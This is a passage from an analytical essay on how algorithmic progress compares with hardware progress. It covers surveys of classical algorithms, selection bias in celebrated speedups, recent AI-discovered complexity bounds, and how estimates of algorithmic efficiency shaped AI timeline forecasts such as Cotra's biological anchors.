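Matthew Barnett returned to the question in 2023 in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. He considered three sources of algorithmic progress, namely theoretical insights that people can adopt quickly, insights that become useful only at large scale, and experiments that need a lot of computing. He argued that the second and third, which correspond to Hanson's two versions of the hardware explanation, could explain why the rates match, but that the first could not. He tentatively concluded that computing power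 might be the ultimate source of both hardware and algorithmic progress.

Both writers may have been explaining a looser match than they thought. In Grace's figures, algorithms improved at 30% to 200% of the hardware rate, and the exact tie for the Poisson equation occurs at only one grid size. The rough similarity still needs explaining, but an explanation doesn't have to assume that algorithms followed hardware closely.

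### How the explanations have fared

Hanson's prediction does poorly in theoretical computer science. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers created 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and improved 34% of the existing ones, and that both rates fell in later decades. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress in exact serial algorithms peaked in the 1970s and in parallel algorithms in the 1980s. Progress in serial algorithms therefore slowed decades before progress in serial hardware did, and progress in parallel algorithms peaked long before most computers had several cores. A simpler explanation for some of the slowdown is that researchers had fewer improvements left to find, since around half of the problems in one dataset that Li and colleagues cite already have algorithms whose running time can't be improved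 by more than a constant factor.

Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s, parallel algorithms had improved for more problems than serial algorithms had. Hanson was right about the direction of the shift, but it began about two decades too early to fit his explanation. These studies also count theoretical improvements, while he was at least as interested in the speed of working programs.

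Working programs give mixed support for his theory. Linear programming fits it, because both hardware and algorithms improved much more slowly after 2004 than before, but SAT solvers that use a single core kept improving. Factoring contradicts the other half of the prediction, because sieving is easy to spread over many processors, yet its algorithms improved more slowly after 2000 than in the 1990s.

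Tests of new software on old machines help separate the two versions of the hardware explanation. An algorithm that researchers needed fast machines only to discover should also run well on older machines, while one with a high overhead should do well only on newer ones. In chess, Stockfish was much better than older engines even at the speeds of 1990s computers, so its improvements did not depend on running on modern machines. A purely theoretical insight would also work at those speeds, but many of Stockfish's changes relied on test games that took a lot of computing. For SAT, the gain from new solvers was about three times as large on the new machine as on the old one, so much of their advantage depended on newer hardware. The linear programming methods designed for graphics processors depend on it even more.

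Language models provide the best evidence that some algorithms help mainly at scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically. Epoch AI notes that this estimate extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of computation.

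A shortage of hardware does not prevent such discoveries. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with limited computing power by improving its algorithms. But the most effective improvements work best at scale.

The evidence on experiments is also divided. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation researchers used to develop a set of innovations. For innovations that took significant resources, the amount doubled every year. Yet researchers could have developed half of all the innovations with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Computing power therefore cannot have been the main constraint on every new idea, though it may have become more important.

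These explanations also matter for policy. Hanson concluded that governments should subsidize hardware research rather than algorithm research, because better algorithms would arrive anyway, if a little later. He also thought self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies similar reasoning to restrictions on AI, and treats scale-dependent gains as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress would not work unless computing power were limited too. Peter Barnett's results suggest that limits on computing power alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

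## Whether the well-known cases are typical of algorithms

Hanson and Barnett tried to explain why algorithms had kept pace with hardware. A sceptic can answer that there may be little to explain, because the match could come from the choice of examples. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers can measure algorithmic progress only where somebody already keeps track of performance, through benchmarks, records or competitions.
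2. People do this mainly in fields where speed matters a great deal and specialists are working hard to improve it.
3. Writers who want to illustrate progress pick the fields, and the problems within them, that have improved most.
4. Most software is nothing like this. A payroll system has no annual championship, and its developers usually care more about features than speed.

If all four are right, the famous figures overstate how much algorithms have improved in general.

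### Fields, problems and starting dates

Grace raised several of these concerns about her own survey. She thought the problems people talk about most might be ones with unusually fast or slow progress, and she advised readers to consider an author's motives. She described the physics simulations in her survey as "selected after the fact to exhibit performance increases due to software", and noted that integer programming had also attracted attention because of its gains. She expected qualities that are easy to measure to improve faster than vaguer ones. For example, it is easier to test a speech recognition program in one setting than to find out how many settings it works in.

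A single problem can be unrepresentative of its field, even if the field was chosen fairly. The production-planning model behind the claim of a 43-million-fold speedup gained 13 to 18 times as much from better algorithms as the average linear program did.

The starting date can matter even more. Sherry and Thompson give the history of the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed the problem with a brute-force method that took about n³ steps. He soon reduced this to n², Michael Shamos reduced it to n log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane reduced it to n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold gain in five years. Someone who starts measuring in 1983 will find no gain, and none is possible, because any method has to read all n numbers. The trillionfold gain is also rather hypothetical, because nobody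 would have used the brute-force method on a list that long. At a million steps a second, it would have taken about 30,000 years.

Grace's remedy was to give more weight to assessments planned before the results were known. "Competitions are better than retrospective analyses", she wrote, and problems singled out early are better than those chosen after some progress. Her SAT data support the rule, since the formulas that Marques-Silva picked afterwards show far faster progress than the competition results.

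Competitions don't remove the bias entirely. Grace notes that organizers drew the random formulas from distributions at the limit of what existing solvers could handle, and that they may have kept old formulas because those were still suitably difficult. She also sees some use in an optimistic sample, since it shows how fast progress can be.

### A survey of textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson ran the main test of whether the famous cases are typical. They wanted a list of problems that nobody had chosen for their rate of improvement, so they started from what students learn. They identified 11 subfields from courses at 20 leading universities, including combinatorics, databases, computer graphics and bioinformatics. For each subfield, they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57 books.

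"How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?" (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families. It covered the 113 families that a textbook treated as important and that at least one research paper had addressed. Sorting by comparison, for example, is one family with 18 algorithms. Sherry and Thompson searched more than 1,137 research papers for each family's first algorithm and every later one that lowered the worst-case running time. The average family had eight algorithms, but only 1.44 of them improved on the first.

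Sherry and Thompson turned this history into a rate by dividing the steps the old algorithm needs by the steps the new one needs, for a problem of a given size, and spreading the gain over the years. They could do this for 110 families. They compared the results with the growth in processor performance on the SPECint benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly gain | Algorithmic share for the median family |
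|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 34% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 47% |

The last column converts the medians into the measure used for solvers, assuming that hardware improved by 32% a year. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the study, cites a 50,000-fold gain in hardware since 1978, which implies that rate. On a billion items, the median family comes close to the even split reported for linear programming. On a thousand items, hardware accounts for most of the improvement. Sherry and Thompson calculate that the median family's algorithmic gains overtake those from hardware only at about a trillion items.

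The draft divided the same literature into 128 families instead of 113, and its results were almost identical, including the same three medians. The findings therefore don't depend much on how the literature is divided into families.

But the median family is a poor guide to the others, because many of the rates cluster at two extremes. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement at any of the three sizes, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In that 14%, researchers typically switched from a method whose running time grows exponentially with the problem's size to one whose running time grows only as a power of that size.

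Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. A thief could try all 10,000 combinations of a lock with four ten-digit dials, but no computer could try all the combinations of a lock with 50. An algorithm that avoids this exponential growth makes problems solvable that faster hardware never could. Such improvements can also happen very quickly. Finding the best possible arrangement of a search tree takes exponential time by brute force. In 1971 Donald Knuth found an n³ method, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced the time to n log n.

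These results suggest that the well-known cases are better than average. Grace's survey separates hardware gains from algorithmic gains in five domains, and in four of them the algorithmic gains were at least as large. If five algorithm families were drawn at random from Sherry and Thompson's list, the chance of four or more such results would be about 3% at a problem size of one million and 11% at one billion. The comparison is loose because Grace mostly used measured performance and several of her figures are rough midpoints.

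### Whether hidden constants spoil the comparison

Worst-case running times leave out constant factors, so a method that takes 4n steps and one that takes 400n steps both count as n. If newer algorithms tended to have larger constants, Sherry and Thompson would have overstated progress.

They also counted steps in more detail to check whether constant factors affected the results. Only 11% of the papers gave a step count, so for most algorithms they worked it out from the published outline of the method. Counting sort, for example, makes four passes over the data, so it takes about 4n steps and its constant is 4. They could do this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. For a problem size of one million, including the constants barely changed the gains. In the families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants fell by 28% on average.

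Sherry and Thompson acknowledge that the other 35% of families could be different, because a complicated algorithm is harder to count and more likely to have a large constant. Their example is the matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990. As far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented it or its successors, because the constants are so large.

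The list of families has its own biases. Textbooks tend to include problems with elegant solutions, which favors successful research, but they also include old problems whose optimal solutions were found long ago. The first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method, which inflates the gain. Every family also counts equally, regardless of how often it is used. The results therefore describe the typical textbook problem, which may be very different from the problems that take up most computing time.

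### What a worst-case measure leaves out

The strongest objection to Sherry and Thompson is that they did not measure the kind of progress that made the well-known cases famous. They counted only exact methods that guarantee a correct answer, and only reductions in the total number of steps in the worst case. This excludes approximate methods, programs that spread the same work over more processors, and programs that need less memory. It also excludes chess and weather forecasting, where nobody can verify that an answer is the best possible.

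Worst-case guarantees can miss a lot of progress, as they do for SAT. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) note in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that trying every combination of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and that no known method was guaranteed to solve SAT in general in even 1.99999ⁿ steps. By that measure, SAT solving had made almost no progress in decades. Yet the winning solver of the 2022 competition solved six times as many of that year's formulas as a leading solver from 2001. Solvers can exploit structure in real formulas that worst-case formulas lack.

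Linear programming is a similar case. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) recounts that Jack Edmonds, who helped establish worst-case running time as the standard for a good algorithm, warned in 1965 that a rigid criterion could discourage useful methods. He gave the simplex method as an example, since nobody knew how good it was by his standard. The usual versions of the method later turned out to need exponential time in the worst case. Decades of refinements made it hundreds of times faster in practice, but none of them would count as progress under Sherry and Thompson's definition.

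Sherry and Thompson also set the improvement to zero for problems that still take exponential time. Going from 2²ⁿ steps to 2ⁿ is an enormous gain, but when n is one billion, neither method is practical. The rule makes sense at the sizes they chose, but it also gives zero to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, if its best exact methods still take exponential time. Yet researchers solved a 49-city problem exactly in 1954 and one with 85,900 points in 2006.

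This may explain a good part of the cluster that showed no progress. Of all the families, 31% began with exponential methods, and 14% made the enormous gains that usually come from replacing them. If the second group came mostly from the first, about 17% of the families still had exponential methods, which is more than a third of those that barely improved. Some of these have probably seen large practical gains.

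### Breakthroughs worth one percent

A worst-case measure can also count gains that nobody could use. Two results from October 2026 show how small a celebrated improvement can be. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, as −5, 1 and 4 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades, researchers had found only savings too small to lower either exponent.

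Many theorists believed that nobody could lower the exponents in the running times for 3SUM and APSP. They used these assumptions to argue that dozens of other problems were hard, by proving that a faster method for one of those problems would give a faster method for 3SUM or APSP. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions with an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude. It reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

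The method's main step multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. Claude adapted a fast multiplication method that Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out the operations that serve only unwanted entries. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into this task, but they did so to show that the task was hard.

The new algorithms are hugely important in theory, but their gain by Sherry and Thompson's measure is tiny. If constants are ignored, the speedup is n^0.0008 for 3SUM and n^0.0005 for APSP, or 1.1% and 0.7% when n is one million. The new 3SUM method would be twice as fast as the textbook one only for a list of at least 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the universe. By contrast, an older kind of improvement that saves only a factor of log₂ n makes 3SUM about 20 times faster when n is one million, and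 would remain ahead of the new method until n had more than 5,000 digits.

Other people improved the 3SUM result within days. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such bounds, lists a computer-checked proof from 11 October with an exponent of 1.962. At that exponent the gain for a million numbers is 69%, and the speed doubles at about 83 million. The site also shows how unevenly AI has moved other bounds:

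| Problem | Earlier bound | Bound in October 2026 | Gain at a size of one million, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.962 | 69% |
| Multiplying two N × N matrices | N^2.371 | N^2.25 | 131% (N = 1,000, so a million entries) |
| Fourier transform | n log n | n (log n)^0.99898 | 0.3% |

The matrix result looks the most useful, but the table ignores constant factors, which were large enough to make earlier methods of this kind impractical.

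SAT is an even more extreme case. In late October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time for SAT with three-part clauses must grow exponentially. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) found that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every combination of values unless the formula is too large for any computer's memory.

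Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, made a similar calculation for Anthropic's method and found that no algorithm in a broad class that includes it can beat the best older ones on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many hardness results survive these algorithms in a slightly weaker form, under an older hypothesis that remains plausible.

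AI has clearly increased how often researchers improve theoretical bounds. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) estimates that around 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM and a similar number to APSP, so one algorithm improved the bounds for dozens of problems at once. Repeating Sherry and Thompson's survey today could show a sharp rise in the number of algorithm families improved this decade, but little change in the median yearly gain. The quick progress from 1.9992 to 1.962 is a reason not to assume the gains will stay this small.

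### Compilers and ordinary software

None of this evidence covers the fourth step of the sceptic's argument, that most software has nobody working to make it faster. Compilers offer a way to test this claim, because a better compiler can speed up a program even if its developers don't try to.

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed a gloomy counterpart to Moore's law, that better compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. He assumed that turning on a compiler's optimizations makes a typical program four times faster, and that people had been researching such optimizations for 36 years. A fourfold gain is two doublings, which over 36 years is one every 18 years.

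Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tested this on two standard sets of programs, comparing the best published speeds with the speeds he measured with optimization off. Optimization made programs that work mainly with whole numbers 3.3 times faster on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times faster. Scott calculated that these gains amounted to 2.8% and 4.9% a year over 45 years of compiler research, compared with 60% a year for hardware. On a logarithmic scale, compilers contributed about 6% of the combined gain for the first group and 9% for the second.

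The test is indirect because it measures the effect of optimization today and assumes that compilers once did no optimization. Scott noted that his compiler still produced fairly good code with optimization turned off, so he may have understated the gain.

A blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compares compilers more directly. Its author used versions of the LLVM compiler from 2010 and 2020 to compile a library that processes 3D models. Proebsting's law predicts a 50% speedup over that period, but the newer compiler's code typically ran 10–20% faster, and compilation took about twice as long. The author suggested, half in jest, that the doubling time should be 50 years, and warned readers not to take the test too seriously. The library's developers had already tuned it by hand, which left the compiler less to improve.

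These figures may understate what compilers have contributed. Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015) mentions that some compiler techniques later move into hardware, where their benefits count as hardware progress. Scott also cites the argument that optimization lets programmers use more convenient languages without losing too much speed, in which case some of the progress appears as easier programming.

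More importantly, a compiler almost never replaces a program's basic method. Ordinary software can also gain from better methods when its developers use a database or sorting routine that specialists have improved. Proebsting's law is therefore closer to a lower limit on software progress than an estimate of it, though that limit is very low compared with the gains of solvers.

The law also describes only the gains people have made, which may be much smaller than the gains available. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and his co-authors argue that decades of reliable hardware progress let programmers save their own time by writing slower code. As a result, a large amount of code is slower than it could be. The matrix program that Leiserson's group made 60,000 times faster is an extreme example of slow code that needed only more effort to improve. Much of its speedup came from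 processor cores and special instructions that the original program had not used.

Leiserson and his co-authors expect the gains from fixing slow programs to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. A faster chip used to speed up nearly every program, but programmers have to find and fix slow programs one at a time. If a program rarely runs, the savings may not pay for the programmer's time.

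AI could change this by reducing the effort the work takes. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Claude's conversion of factoring software to run on graphics processors and the AI-improved SAT solvers are similar examples. But people publicized all these cases because they succeeded, and speed was already valuable in each, so they are subject to the same selection effect as the older ones.

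### How much of the sceptical claim survives

The evidence contradicts the strongest version of the sceptical claim, that algorithms have generally contributed little and the famous cases are flukes. Sherry and Thompson chose their problems without regard to success, and for problems of size one billion, 43% of the algorithm families improved faster than hardware. Their method also does not count practical progress in fields such as SAT solving.

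It is reasonable to expect algorithms to account for around half of the progress on large, demanding problems that specialists have worked on for decades, although many individual problems of this kind have barely improved. Half is too high for small problems, where the median family's share was about a sixth. It is probably much too high for the large body of software that nobody has tried to make faster, although the evidence there comes mostly from compilers. Figures in the tens of thousands, like the one for the planning model, are not typical even of their own fields.

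## How the estimates entered forecasts of AI timelines

To predict when advanced AI will arrive, a forecaster needs a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which helps show how soon a training run that nobody can afford today will become affordable. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which the foundation defines as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

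### From a computing requirement to a date

Cotra's model starts with the number of operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. It then projects how many operations a dollar will buy, how much a developer will spend on one training run, and how far better algorithms will reduce the requirement. Training becomes affordable in the first year when

spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ requirement with 2020 methods

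The left-hand side is effective compute, with 2020 as the base year. Its growth rate is the sum of the reciprocals of the three halving or doubling times, T, in years:

doublings of effective compute per year = 1/T(price) + 1/T(spending) + 1/T(algorithms)

Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest training run, $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years until 2040 (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given result every two years, effective compute grows by 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.4 doublings a year, or about 2.6-fold.

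Cotra worked mostly on estimating the requirement, using six biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Another anchor gives the AI as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The remaining three assume a neural network that does roughly as much computation as a brain, and differ in how long the network has to work on a task before it learns from the result. The weighted combination of the anchors runs from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³.

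The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can move the forecast date by decades. Suppose the largest affordable training run falls short of the requirement by a factor of one million, or about 20 doublings. If spending stays flat, Cotra's price assumption alone gives 0.4 doublings a year, which would close the gap in about 50 years.

| Algorithmic halving time | Total doublings per year | Years to close the gap |
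|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 14 |
| 2.5 years | 0.8 | 25 |
| 6.6 years | 0.55 | 36 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.4 | 50 |

The shortest and longest of these halving times both come from Grace's survey. She gives one year for integer programming, and her summary implies 6.6 years for SAT, so the choice between these two classical domains shifts the date by 22 years. The rate of algorithmic progress matters much less when budgets are also rising quickly. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in 7, 9 and 10 years under the same three halving times.

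### The ImageNet measurement

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms came from Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which Hinton's team used to win the 2012 ImageNet contest. Working mostly from public code, they trained each network to that accuracy and counted the operations. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much computation per pass.

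A 44-fold gain in seven years means that the computation needed for the same performance halved every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown put the gain from Moore's law over the same period at 11-fold, which would make the algorithmic share 61% on a logarithmic scale. The measurement was sensitive to small choices in training, and changing how quickly the learning rate fell often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training data instead of 90, they would have lost almost no accuracy, and the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

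Hernandez and Brown then compared their result with the older domains. They quoted Grace's headline finding and added a longer series from Bixby's data on integer programming, in which speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. This was a gain of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. They knew of no related field in which more progress had been measured. They called the integer programming series "linear programming", a label that Cotra repeated, although linear programming itself hardly improved between 2004 and 2015.

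The older record made the ImageNet result less surprising to Hernandez and Brown (2020). They reasoned that an "algorithmic Moore's Law" might cover chess, SAT solving, operations research and AI training, since all are optimization problems that people care about, but they left the question open.

They also combined their figure with growth in physical computation. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed only 20% of that growth. This is much lower than the 61% from the comparison with Moore's law because that comparison leaves out larger budgets and more chips per run, which account for most of the 300,000-fold increase.

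### What Cotra took from the older domains

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her report. Scott Alexander reprints the relevant section in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra decided not to examine Grace's survey in detail because Grace had written it largely before the deep learning boom, mostly about other tasks, and in a form that was hard to convert into halving times. She relied instead on Paul Christiano, one of the report's technical advisers, who knew the survey. He thought Grace's six domains were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

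That summary implies somewhat faster progress than the survey supports. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, Grace's headline estimate that algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware corresponds to halving times of two to four years. The slow end falls to 36 months only if hardware doubles every 18 months. The summary figure for SAT is far outside the range in both cases.

Cotra treated both sets of halving times as "anchoring points" and then lengthened them, mainly because they came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so any reduction in the computation needed to train one would have to be a by-product of work on other things. That reduction might also require separate advances in areas such as vision, language and motor control. She wrote that there was "massive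 room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

She gave each anchor its own halving time and a limit on how far algorithms could ever reduce the requirement.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (operations) | Halving time | Limit on total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
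| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The classical estimates seem to have had little influence here. Cotra's halving times are 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as the 16 months estimated from ImageNet. All but one fall towards the slow end of Christiano's range, so the older domains may have made the adjustment look reasonable. But she calculated no numbers from those domains, and she had Grace's results only second-hand. In *AMA*, an online question session a few months later, Cotra (2021) named Grace's paper and the ImageNet paper as the two sources she relied on, but did not say how she weighed them.

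### Limits that could matter more than rates

The limits drew much less comment than the halving times, but they could have a larger effect. In Cotra's model, better algorithms cut the median requirement for the medium-horizon network 1,000-fold by 2040, to 3 × 10³¹ operations, and reach their limit. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and her price trend raises that to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ by 2040. Spending has by then reached about $180 billion, enough for 4.6 × 10³⁰ operations. The requirement is still 6.5 times larger, and the gap closes between about 2043 and 2047, depending on how fast spending keeps growing.

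Now suppose algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020. They reach the 1,000-fold limit in 2026 and the requirement then stays at 3 × 10³¹, so training becomes affordable in the same year as before. Without the limit, it becomes affordable in 2032. (This assumes that the requirement falls at a constant rate until it reaches the limit.)

The limits may also explain a finding from a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar and the institute put the answers of the tournament's superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) into Cotra's model. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, but much less optimistic about prices and spending. Their answers moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. The tournament's question about algorithms covered only ImageNet,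 so Hadshar also tried a slower rate of progress to allow for the difference between that task and transformative AI, but this did not significantly change the results.

### Objections at the time

MaxRa, a participant in Cotra's question session with a background in cognitive science, found Grace's survey unsatisfying as evidence about AI because fields such as SAT, factoring and scheduling seemed "only weakly analogous" to the development of general thinking. MaxRa wrote that hundreds of researchers in those fields study specific problems in great depth to find slightly better solutions, while AI had advanced through pioneers who found relatively simple new designs. MaxRa suggested studying younger fields of computer science instead. Earlier in the exchange, Cotra had asked whether the existing trend already reflected arguments like these. She also reported that some people with shorter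 timelines thought she was underestimating the next five years of algorithmic progress, because they expected an influx of researchers aided by AI tools.

Another participant recommended a working paper by Sherry and colleagues as more exhaustive than Grace's survey. In the published version, the median algorithm family improved by 28% a year on the largest problems, equivalent to a halving time of 2.8 years. This is close to the middle of Cotra's range, so a broader sample of classical algorithms would not have helped and would instead have made her more confident in that range.

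Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the assumption of a steady efficiency trend by applying it to the past. According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate, he argued that methods from before deep learning should then have matched the results of 2021 with only about fifty times the computation. (Fifty-fold is 5.6 halvings, or 14 years at 2.5 years each.) He expected new paradigms that no such trend could represent.

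Hernandez and Brown had raised a milder form of this problem, since their method leaves out the advances behind each new result. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, could have taken at least 1,000 times as much computation. They therefore thought 25-fold was probably too low for the most advanced systems. Cotra applied their figure to such a system but adjusted it downward.

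Other critics focused on how the model handled uncertainty. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett objected that the model used single estimates for prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, so its final probabilities did not reflect uncertainty about them. He also thought that Cotra's hardware forecast was too optimistic, and that similar caution might apply to algorithms if their progress depended on hardware. A reader replied that adding uncertainty would make very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, also objected to the single values in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He expected faster algorithmic progress, changed the inputs, and arrived at a median of 2030 or earlier for human-level AI.

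The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that a forecast could discuss brains and evolution in elaborate detail yet depend mostly on a few trends, and that the trend for algorithms was based on a single paper about image classifiers. He thought Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong to single out Moore's law as the crucial assumption, but that his side remark about algorithms identified the real weakness.

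### What replaced the assumption

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, chiefly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. She also raised, nearly tenfold, her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. She described her projections of algorithms, prices and spending as simple trendlines to which she had not given much thought, and wanted a model in which progress depends on investment in research. She did not give a new rate of efficiency gains in the post, and a commenter asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years when newer data suggested it doubled every year.

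By the end of 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI had made a better measurement. They estimated that algorithms for computer vision had improved 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), halving the computation needed every nine months. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* used this rate. The model combines the same kinds of trend as Cotra's but derives the requirement from scaling laws, which relate a network's performance to its size, data and computation. Modellers could now take the rate of algorithmic progress from machine learning instead of the classical domains.

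According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE kept Cotra's method for estimating the requirement and added the effect of AI on its own development. The rates have kept rising. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, which provides estimates for a recent timeline model, gives a rate of about fourfold a year. It raises this to 6.3-fold to account for algorithms whose advantage grows with the amount of computation, though its author was highly uncertain about the size of that adjustment. Estimates from two other researchers come to about 4.5-fold.

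### How the old assumption scored

In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs of Cotra's and Davidson's models against Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. According to Alexander, both models were close on prices and spending, but they used a rate of algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%. The table compares these rates with the other estimates.

| Estimate | Halving time | Yearly gain |
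|---|---|---|
| Cotra's six anchors | 2–3.5 years | 22–41% |
| Christiano's summary of Grace | 13–36 months | 26–90% |
| Superforecasters, ImageNet | 19 months | 54% |
| Hernandez and Brown, ImageNet | 16 months | 68% |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | 9 months | 150% |
| Epoch AI's figure in Crox's comparison | 7.6 months | 200% |
| Inputs for a recent timeline model | 4.5–6 months | 300–530% |

The newer figures are uncertain too, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2026, a gain of 100% a year, is well above anything Cotra assumed.

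In Crox's comparison, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while the two models had projected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference and physical computation for the rest. A millionfold increase takes about 11 years at the projected rate and 6 at the actual one. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. In her own model, that is true only if her limits on algorithmic progress are also removed. By one estimate, in *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, the computation needed to train a model at GPT-3's level has already fallen 170-fold. That is more than she thought possible for two of her anchors, though GPT-3 is a much easier target than transformative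 AI.

Lengthening the halving times explains only part of Cotra's error. Without that change, she would have assumed gains of 68% a year, which is still far too slow. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* applied the 16-month halving time to machine learning in general and projected a 160-fold gain by the end of the decade, which would take less than five years at Epoch AI's rate. Rates from the classical domains would not have corrected the mistake either, since even integer programming, the fastest of them, gained only 90% a year.

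Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks. Results for SAT and linear programming had shown a similar pattern, with larger gains on harder or larger problems. However, Hernandez and Brown found almost the same halving time, 17 months, for a higher level of accuracy on ImageNet.

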